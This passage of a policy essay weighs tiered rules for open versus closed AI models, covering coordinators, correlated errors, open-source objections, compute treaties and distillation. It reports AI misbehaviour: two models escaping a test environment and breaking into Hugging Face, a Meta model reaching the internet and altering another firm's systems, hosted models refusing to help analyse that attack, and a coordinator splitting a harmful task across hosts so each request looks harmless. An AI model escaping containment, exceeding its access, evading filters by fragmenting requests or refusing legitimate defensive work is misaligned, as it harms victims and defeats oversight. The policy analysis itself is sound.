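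The strongest coordinator results of 2026 also depend on closed models. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two coordinators from Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up. Fugu picks one model for each request, using a small add-on that scores the available models. Sakana AI trained it on problems with known answers, after running every model on each problem several times. Fugu-Ultra can instead arrange several models in a workflow. The company reports that its coordinators beat the leading publicly accessible models and roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which the coordinators could not call.

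The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) points out that Fugu still depends on the models it coordinates, and that Sakana AI used proprietary ones such as Claude Opus for its benchmarks. Such a system does little to weaken the closed tier's controls, since each host can still see and refuse the requests it receives. The main worry is that a coordinator could split a harmful task among different hosts so that each request looks harmless on its own.

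Teams of open models have also done well. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. Open models reached 95% of the quality of closed ones at about a twenty-fourth of the cost, and teams of more than 64 agents did no better than smaller ones. *SAT* (2026) reports that small models trained to work as a team matched or beat large ones. Both papers studied teams of language models rather than collections of narrow tools.

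Coordination can also make a team's answers less accurate. In *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a coordinator read the team's answers and gave each member advice. With one model, gemma-4-31B, this lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 points compared with a simple vote.

### When models make the same mistakes

How much a team can gain depends on whether its members fail on the same questions. Suppose three specialists each get 60% of questions right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so a perfect router would be right 93.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, a perfect router would be right 60% of the time. If they never all fail on the same question, it would be right 100% of the time.

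The ten models in *The Avengers* averaged 50% accuracy. If ten such models made independent errors, at least one would be right on 99.9% of questions. In fact, at least one was right on 83.7%, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or have features in common. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the problem by comparing pairs of answers:

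shared failure = pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer

An evaluator could use this to find out which open models would perform well together. Specialists built from the same base model would probably share more errors than unrelated specialists.

Even the perfect router with independent errors would usually fail on a long job. At 93.6% accuracy per step, it would finish a 20-step task without a mistake in about 27% of attempts (0.936²⁰). The next table compares other ways of using the three specialists, assuming all errors are independent.

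| Method at each step | Correct per step | Finishes 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 60% | 0.004% |
| Majority vote of three | 64.8% | 0.02% |
| Perfect router | 93.6% | 27% |
| Up to six attempts with a reliable check | 99.6% | 92% |

Checking helps far more than voting here. A coordinator can often check code by running it, and then it doesn't have to identify the most reliable specialist in advance. A plan for a laboratory experiment is much harder to check without doing the experiment. If the specialists always made the same mistakes, every method in the table would fall to 60% per step.

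Voting works very well when each step is easy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It treated each move as a separate task, asked a language model for several answers, and accepted one when it had enough votes. It made no mistakes, although a few moves needed more than five rounds of voting.

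To see why this is possible, suppose there are only two possible answers to each step, the model is right with probability p, and an answer wins when it leads by three votes. The chance of choosing correctly is:

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

A model with a 99.8% chance of getting each step right (p = 0.998) would make about 2,000 mistakes in a million steps without voting. With voting, it would have about a 99% chance of making none. At p = 0.6, the same vote is right only 77% of the time, so the system would correctly finish fewer than 1% of 20-step tasks.

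The puzzle is an unusually favourable case, because it has a known solution that anyone can break into tiny, similar steps. Most valuable work is harder to divide. Even so, evaluators testing a model on long tasks should let it use voting and check its work.

### How far routing undermines the tiers

A router that only selects among models can do only what at least one of them can already do. If no open model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid, adding a better router won't make that possible. But a router does make existing abilities easier to use, and it can combine several narrow models into one product. A rule that restricts models only for being broad would miss that product, whereas under a hazard-based rule the abilities inside it would already have been assessed.

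Splitting a job into parts can let several models do together what none could do alone. Suppose one model can translate Japanese but can't write software, and another can write software but reads only English. Together they can turn a Japanese specification into a working program. In the same way, several models that each passed a hazard test could together complete a dangerous project. This is the best argument that routing can defeat a tiered rule.

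But a coordinator has to divide the project, give clear instructions, notice mistakes and fit the results together. In current systems, the coordinator is usually a general language model. ToolOrchestra's coordinator and Fugu both started as general language models. Conductor, a coordinator that *GVS5H* (2026) describes, is a language model with seven billion parameters. In *ODSA* (2026), a design from November, the workers are fresh copies of the model that coordinates them. A strict breadth rule would therefore close the coordinator even if it left every specialist open.

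A more lenient rule might not restrict the coordinating model. In Burden and colleagues' trial, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters scored 3.68, below their suggested cut-off of 4.0, so a coordinator of about that size could stay open. A person can also do the coordinating. The time and skill required would stop many casual users, but not an expert with a few months to spare.

On present evidence, routing weakens a tiered rule without making it useless. The systems that match the frontier use frontier models, and the teams of open models that do well include general models that a strict rule would have barred. None of these experiments rebuilt a leading assistant from models as narrow as a transcription system. However, under a new rule, people could still use the general models that are already public as coordinators.

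### Rules for coordinators and assembled systems

A regulator would achieve little by putting models trained as coordinators in the closed tier, because people can instruct an ordinary model to coordinate instead. Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% without special training, only 6.5 points less than the trained version, though at three times the cost. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) found that it made little difference whether the strongest or the weakest member led a team of open models, perhaps because criticising an answer is easier than producing one.

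Restricting routers would be worse. The router in *The Avengers* is an embedding model and a table of scores, and its code is public. Companies use similar software to send easy questions to cheap models. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, good routing matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. A rule broad enough to cover every router would burden ordinary customer-service systems and hospitals that want to keep some questions on their own machines.

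Regulating the assembled system makes more sense when a company offers it to others. Toh and Jain's tiers already treat an agent as a system separate from its model. A company like Sakana AI could test its product as a whole, keep records and limit risky uses. But the product may keep changing, since the company can add new models as they come out. Testing every change would be expensive, especially for small firms. A regulator could require new tests only when an added model noticeably improves the system's performance on a short set of hazardous tasks.

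A deployment rule wouldn't reach someone who assembles a system privately from downloaded models. For that case, evaluators have to act before each model's release, by adding the candidate to a team of the best open models with a good coordinator:

added ability = score of the team with the candidate − score of the team without it

This test measures marginal risk for a team instead of a single model. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a perfect router gains less and less from each extra model, so most narrow models would probably add very little. The evaluators should run the test separately for each serious hazard, because a model that hardly changes the average could still supply the one step that a dangerous project was missing.

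## Objections from open-source advocates

A rule that left only narrow or weak models open would remove most of the open models people now build on. In a letter published on 24 July 2026, a large part of the technology industry asked the US government not to restrict open weights. The letter's argument for open models covers much more than narrow ones.

### The letter of July 2026

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and 235 organisations had signed it by 2 August. A later version lists about 270 signatories, including chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon, developers of open models such as Meta and Mistral, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the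 only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. The signatories had also seen the government order restrictions on two of Anthropic's hosted models six weeks earlier.

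The letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a normal technique. Distillation matters for a tiered rule because it can transfer abilities from hosted models to open ones.

One passage in the letter sounds almost like support for an open tier limited to narrow models. The signatories want organisations to reserve frontier models for the hardest problems and run "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". But they also ask the government to keep "the frontier plural", which the government could not do if every frontier model had to stay on its developer's servers. They concede that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified versions. They oppose prohibition but don't discuss tiers, and their use of the word "premature"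 leaves some room for later limits.

Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and cloud companies rent out the machines that run them. Anthropic's critics point out that it would profit from the opposite policy. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are right.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

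Brooks argues in the AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. Other parties can often reduce the risk at lower cost. For example, DNA suppliers can screen orders, banks can block payments, and software companies can repair flaws.

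Brooks holds that the size of a risk depends on the probability of harm, its severity, and how confident people are in both estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring 3 units of benefit and has an estimated 5% chance of contributing to a disaster causing 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, so the developer should keep the model closed. If a regulator has little confidence in the estimate and discounts the expected harm by four-fifths, it falls to 2 units, and the developer may publish.

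That discount is hard to justify in general. If the true probability could as easily be 1% as 9%, the average is still 5%. Low confidence is a reason to test the model, but not to give the danger less weight. A discount would make more sense if people usually overestimated the dangers of new technology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an early statement of many of these objections, cites the idea of a "tech panic cycle", in which fears rise, peak and then fade as people get used to an invention.

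The evidence has also changed since Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found such a change for biological and chemical weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, describes US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These tests measure the model's safeguards more than the harm it adds, because a model can comply without giving useful help.

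Waiting for better evidence is much riskier once a model is public than while it is hosted. Brooks partly addresses this point by allowing that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing institutes, and record the reasons for their decision. Anthropic's call for mandatory tests is fairly similar. The main disagreement is over inconclusive results, where Brooks's default would favour publication and a cautious regulator would wait.

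### Whether defenders need open models

The letter's main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, made the same argument to Fortune (2026) after the July break-in at the company. Hosted models had refused to analyse the attack, so staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue said.

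Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the intruders as two OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment, and the models that refused to help as Claude Opus and Fable. Closed development therefore failed both to contain the attackers and to help the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that analysing the logs with AI took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. This is one incident, and most of the time saved came from using AI rather than from the model being open, but the staff could use AI on the logs only because they had a capable open model.

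*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, gives a second example. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models in parallel. *Model Panic* concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to the model but not to the ability to find such flaws.

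That conclusion is probably too strong, because Vidoc and Aisle searched software in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching software at large. The result is also awkward for the letter, because if older open models are good enough for this work, both defenders and attackers already have what they need.

Vetted access is the usual alternative. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its basic defensive programme within two days, but the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters in one weekend. Defenders would therefore need approval before an attack, and many small organisations won't think to apply. Delayed release would eventually give them access too, after larger defenders had used the delay to make repairs.

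In its reply to the letter, Anthropic accepts that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. The letter's comparison with software works best in cybersecurity, where a company can run an open model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds within days. Even there, attackers can benefit too. R Street reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip its safety controls.

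### Who holds power over the closed tier

Howard argued in 2023 that anyone with a full model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service. The owner can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model, which widens the gap. Everyone else then has a strong motive to steal the weights or take control of the company that holds them. If a government also licenses development, the licensing board decides who may build the technology, and the largest companies have a strong incentive to influence it.

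Brooks calls the result "digital feudalism", an economy in which people must automate their work but can only rent the tools. The letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this.

Open models also hold down prices. GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, according to R Street. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites a Mozilla report in which open models do about a third of the work but receive 4% of the money. If both shares cover the same market, each unit of work done with open models brings in about a twelfth as much revenue:

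(4 / 33) ÷ (96 / 67) ≈ 0.08

This overstates the saving, because people who run a model on their own machines still pay for hardware and electricity, and they may use it for easier tasks. Even so, the difference is large enough that closing general models would probably cost many users a lot of money.

The concentration objection is weaker when applied to control of the most advanced models. NTIA warned in 2024 that open weights might create only the perception of more competition, since a few companies would still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. It noted that today's dominant technology companies grew up in an era that embraced open-source software. Publishing last year's model also doesn't give outsiders access to the stronger models a company uses internally, which were Howard's main concern.

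Shevlane's suggestion that an independent body set the terms of hosted access answers part of the objection. A government could also require hosts to serve competitors on fair terms. Neither measure would give customers the security of owning a copy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Critics could raise the same concern about a regulator that relied on those companies for expertise and test results.

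### Countries without a frontier developer

A government that can't train a leading model can adapt an open one to its own languages and laws. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, describes how common this is, using a Center for a New American Security index of government-backed projects outside the US and China. Of 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose how they are building their models, and 23 of those start at least partly from an open-weight model.

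| Base model | Uses | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 14 | General language model |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 7 | General language model |
| Gemma (Google) | 6 | General language model |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | General language model |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 3 | Transcription |
| Other | 1 | Not named |

At least 32 of these 36 uses would have been impossible if developers had been allowed to publish only narrow models. The projects include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri. Governments also share the benefit with others, since 43 of the 50 projects have released their own weights or announced that they will.

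The supply of open models is already shrinking without a tiered rule in the US. Chavez notes that Meta considered its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. In October 2026 China published draft export controls, which would cover the strongest general models and agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A tiered rule would draw much the same line. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply for now but is making clear that it can, and that foreign start-ups and research institutions would suffer most.

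China's policy was mixed even before the draft. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping's July speech called for both open source and "security and controllability". The same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to CNAS, the options discussed went as far as barring public release.

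The common reply is that open weights replace one kind of dependence with another. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* makes this argument about European adoption of Chinese models. Lawfare compares those models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to developing countries. That equipment opened the way to dependence on everything connected to it.

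The comparison only partly holds. A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep using that version whatever China decides, but it can't count on getting the next one. With hosted access, it can't count on either. Governments can reduce their dependence by training models from scratch, as 17 of the 40 projects do and another four do in part, though not every country can afford that. A tiered rule could also help by letting trusted governments download closed-tier models under security conditions, though they would still need the supplier's goodwill for each new version.

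### General-purpose technology and small developers

Some advocates object to drawing any line between models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to NTIA for its study of open weights, accepts "open" and "closed" as convenient descriptions but argues that they should not lead to different legal duties. The institute expects how people use AI to matter more than whether its weights are public. In its own submission, GitHub (2024) wanted regulators to judge the finished system, because a model's effects depend on the tools around it and the user's intentions. R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI* warns that arbitrary limits would reduce innovation, competition and transparency.

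Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm, so governments usually regulate how people use it. For AI, Howard would hold users liable for harm, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to critical infrastructure.

These measures would be useful under any release policy, but they work best against companies and people whom a court can identify and fine. An anonymous attacker who runs a downloaded model at home may face no consequences until after a disaster. GitHub's submission concedes that open weights could make a real difference to individuals and smaller groups, who, unlike states, may not be able to build powerful models themselves.

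Small developers have a more practical objection, which concerns liability. Many proposed rules exempt models that cost little to train, but Brooks argues that a developer whose open model crosses the cost threshold suddenly faces unclear liability for whatever strangers do with it. A company that hosts its model can monitor users and comply much more easily.

Compliance costs would rise less sharply at the threshold if crossing it only triggered tests, as Heim and Koessler propose, and if regulators helped to pay for those tests. The exemption for less capable models that Amodei welcomed would spare many small developers the paperwork entirely. But most small developers adapt other people's models. Brooks counts more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. The exemption would do little for these developers if a rule prevented the open release of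 the base models they need.

### Research on large models

GitHub argues that public weights let scientists reproduce each other's results. It also says researchers credit open models with advances in safety and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

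Much of the evidence about tiered release came from experiments on open general models, including work on removing Llama 2-Chat's safety training and removing hazardous knowledge from trained models. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only through an API, so it did not measure the effects of retraining.

Small models are not a full substitute for large ones, because results can change with size, as they did in Roland and colleagues' experiments. Tendencies such as resisting shutdown may also barely appear in a model too weak to plan. Howard observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar argument, justifying their work on frontier models partly by saying that safety researchers need access to the best ones.

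Vetted access could meet much of this need. Özcan and colleagues accept that open models enable breakthrough research. A researcher who got the full weights through their verified downloads could do nearly everything an open release would allow, except pass the model on. Others would find it harder to check the work, because each would need approval for the same version. The host might also be slow to approve a critic. An independent body should therefore decide who qualifies, and the scheme should keep old versions available after the host retires them.

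Delayed release is a simpler solution for research that doesn't require the newest model. Most academic studies of open models already use ones behind the frontier. But delay doesn't help researchers who want to find a new model's flaws while people are relying on it.

### Which rules the objections hit

How much force these objections have depends on where a rule draws its line.

| Objection | Only narrow models open | General models open below a low compute limit | Open unless tests find a serious hazard |
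|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence of harm | Strong, because harmless general models stay closed | Strong if the limit closes models, weak if it only triggers tests | Weak, except when results are inconclusive |
| Defenders need access | Strong | Strong | Applies mainly to the best cyber models |
| Power and prices | Strong | Moderate, because weak models still compete | Applies to whichever models fail |
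| National dependence | Strong | Depends on whether useful base models pass | Moderate, because most adaptable models may pass |
| Arbitrary lines | Strong | Strong | Moderate, because the rule still judges models and not uses |
| Research access | Strong | Strong for work on large models | Applies to hazardous models |

All of these objections apply to a strict limit on breadth. It would have denied Hugging Face access to GLM-5.2 and Greece's government access to Llama without requiring anyone to show that either model was dangerous. Raising a compute limit weakens several of the objections, but the limit would still restrict some models solely because of their size.

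The concentration and research objections still apply to the models that a hazard-based rule closes. Howard would also reject such a rule in principle, because he wants governments to regulate uses. Brooks could probably accept a version in which few models failed and solid evidence supported each failure. Those conditions may become harder to meet as models improve. Meta signed the July letter, but according to Chavez, the company's own review found that Muse Spark, before safeguards, crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. If most frontier models fail in the same way, a hazard-based rule will close nearly as much of the frontier as a breadth rule would, though it will still leave weaker general models open.

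## Objections from advocates of restriction

Some critics think a tiered rule would leave too much open. They argue that nobody can undo a mistaken release, that published models become more capable over time, that each release makes the next one easier to defend, and that abilities pass from closed models to open ones. But even their most detailed proposal would leave some models open.

### What restriction advocates would leave open

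The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the group, which the United States and China would lead. Its main limits apply to training:

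| Training run | What the treaty would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, with access to the code and data |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

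Training a model with one billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, and training one with 14 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 10^24. The training limits do not separately restrict publication, so a developer could apparently publish any model it could legally train. Weak general models would therefore stay open, and a large medical model might be open too. But nobody could legally train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24).

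Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on what a model can do, but like Heim and Koessler, they use compute instead because developers know it before training.

Other advocates would leave much more open. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the review should cover them and that the government should ban any that fail. But MacCarthy calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea". During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the system, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less rigorously because its weights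 will be public.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would have national regulators license developers. Developers could deploy a system only after making a valid safety case. For an open model, that case would have to cover whatever later owners might do with the model.

In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, define it as either of two things:

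- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so;
- a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

The summary mentions neither model weights nor narrow systems. A transcription model would meet neither definition, so the ban itself would not affect it. A strong open model might be covered sooner than a hosted one, because anyone can modify it. The word "matches" also makes the threshold quite low, close to the level at which Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence.

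The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, but gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, which it could do on a company's servers but not on every computer that held a downloaded copy.

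### When a release turns out to be a mistake

Later safety research doesn't make existing copies of old models safer. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects that by 2035 the safeguards of a model like Anthropic's Fable 5.2 will be trivial to bypass, while help with a biological weapon will be as deadly as it is today. Anthropic can retire Fable 5.2 before then, so the argument applies mainly to open models of similar ability.

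Many developers of open models also include few safeguards to begin with, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may be useless to an attacker, but the developer could not have blocked the request.

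A small annual risk adds up if it never ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster. Over 20 years the chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If better defences halve the annual risk every three years, the total stays below about 5% however long the model circulates. The danger of a mistaken release, which can't be undone, therefore depends heavily on how quickly defences improve.

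MacCarthy also argues that banning a model can still be useful after it has been published. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach the companies that provide these services. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses, much as gun laws reduce gun ownership without ending it. A ban should work fairly well for a model like Kimi K3, which needs dozens of AI chips, but poorly for one that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside US jurisdiction are the main gap, and would require any model sold in the US to comply with safety rules, partly to give China a reason to cooperate.

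Another of MacCarthy's replies is that fine-tuning and distillation can strip safeguards from hosted models too. This is true, but the reply is weaker because a host can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

Because an open release can't be undone, there is good reason to demand a wide safety margin, especially where a mistake could kill many people. The worst plausible mistake with a chess engine or a transcription model is fairly small, so permanence gives little reason to restrict access to them.

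### Why an old limit lets more ability through

Better training methods erode MIRI's limits just as they erode the EU's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years:

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2

Anyone could then train such a model under the treaty without telling an inspector. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single invention can also speed up the fall in the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

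Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general models much more capable or cheaper to train, while leaving research on specific applications alone. This is a very large restriction on science, and they say they dislike it. If they are right that a compute limit can't hold for long without such a ban, a regulator that can't impose one should expect to revise its limit often.

People can also keep improving models they have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, so their proposed treaty would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP instead. That is still enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens.

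That is far more than a person needs to add one dangerous skill. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, they used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is roughly 1/8,000 of the treaty's limit on further training and 1/800 of the level at which inspectors would have to approve a run. Scher and colleagues designed the limits to prevent superintelligence, and they could achieve that while doing almost nothing to prevent this kind of misuse.

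Better prompts and agent programs make a model more capable without any training. The treaty's list of approved training methods doesn't cover prompting, although Scher and colleagues would extend the research ban to some methods for running models. People can also misuse models in combination even when each is safe individually, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024).

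These findings are a serious problem for a rule that tests each model once, alone and with today's tools. A regulator can respond by testing each model in combination with other open models, setting the capability limit low enough to leave a margin for later improvements, and reviewing the limit regularly. But a review can tighten the rule only for future releases, so most of the protection has to come from the margin in place when a model is released.

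### How one release helps to justify another

If a rule compares models with each other, every strong release raises the baseline for the next. Releases also give companies that build products on open models a good reason to oppose limits on later ones. MacCarthy thinks a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association helped keep open models out of the administration's review.

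A developer that cites its own record to show that a new release is safe is also relying on weak evidence. Even if each release had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a developer would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of publishing five models without one. The record is weaker still as evidence about a sixth model, which is probably more capable than the first five.

Still, a decision to release or withhold one model does not bind a developer on the next. Meta published its Llama models for years, then withheld the original version of Muse Spark, and now plans to publish version 1.2.

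Regulators can change course as well. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a different US bill, whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. One early analysis, made with Anthropic's Fable, concluded that the bill would not end open source but that the regulator could change the thresholds. Mowshowitz had not yet read the bill closely and reserved judgement. A regulator with that power could tighten a threshold after a bad release, or loosen it because companies had come to depend on open models.

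The precedent argument is mostly about how people make decisions, so it supports changing how they decide. A regulator could require every developer to show that a release stays within a fixed limit on harm, without counting earlier releases in its favor.

### Distillation from closed models to open ones

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards answers that fail some check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

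Someone who has the teacher's weights can also see how likely the teacher thought every possible next token was. The student then learns by minimising:

loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to it. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 70%, "increases" 20% and "grows" 10%. The student can learn from one example that all three words fit, and roughly how well. A hosted service usually returns only the chosen word. If that word is "rises", the loss becomes −log p_S("rises"), and the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

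In 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, of distilling Anthropic's models through about 25,000 accounts and 29 million exchanges. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would provide 29 billion tokens of training text. Training a 14-billion-parameter student model on all of it once would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the level at which MIRI's treaty requires approval.

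The number of exchanges does not show how much ability the student model gained from them. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei argues that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. He gives no measurements, and his company would benefit from stricter rules on distillation. Results from Burden and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues are mixed on how good distilled models are.

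What a student model learns also depends on which answers the teacher model gives. The teacher's host can withhold hazardous answers, which may be why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, if Moonshot did train it on Fable's outputs. But the host can't withhold good general reasoning or competent tool use, because customers pay for those. Distillation is therefore likely to spread general and agentic ability more easily than the most dangerous specialised knowledge, though further training can add some of that knowledge later, as it did for K3.1 Pro.

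Closing the open tier would not stop distillation, because a company can distil a hosted model and keep the resulting model private. Amodei makes a similar point when he calls open weights "far less relevant" than the government support behind some distillation operations. He would target the operations directly. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, objects that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

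Distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's outputs, is easier when the general model is published, because anyone with a copy can see every output probability and use the model without limits. A tiered rule can address some students by requiring tests before release, regardless of which model they were trained on, but it can do little about a student released in a country without the rule. Distillation therefore shortens the time that an ability stays exclusive to the closed tier, perhaps to months, but it does not turn a narrow model into a general one.

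### Disagreement over what to restrict first

Some people who want to stop advanced AI are not worried about open weights. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a November essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. It concludes that governments should stop frontier development, which would not require a ban on open weights. According to danielms, today's open models are not intelligent enough to start improving themselves this way and can't work alone for long enough, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power to attempt it. The essay also argues that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening. It discloses that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

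This is compatible with the four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability that the UK's AI Security Institute found, because the institute compared open models with hosted models that companies had already released. It also considered a different danger, since an open model that could never improve itself might still help someone break into a hospital's network.

If the plan stops only the leading companies, the developers behind them will keep going and overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Someone would then have to stop the developers of open models as well, or at least cap what they train, so the two approaches differ mainly in timing.

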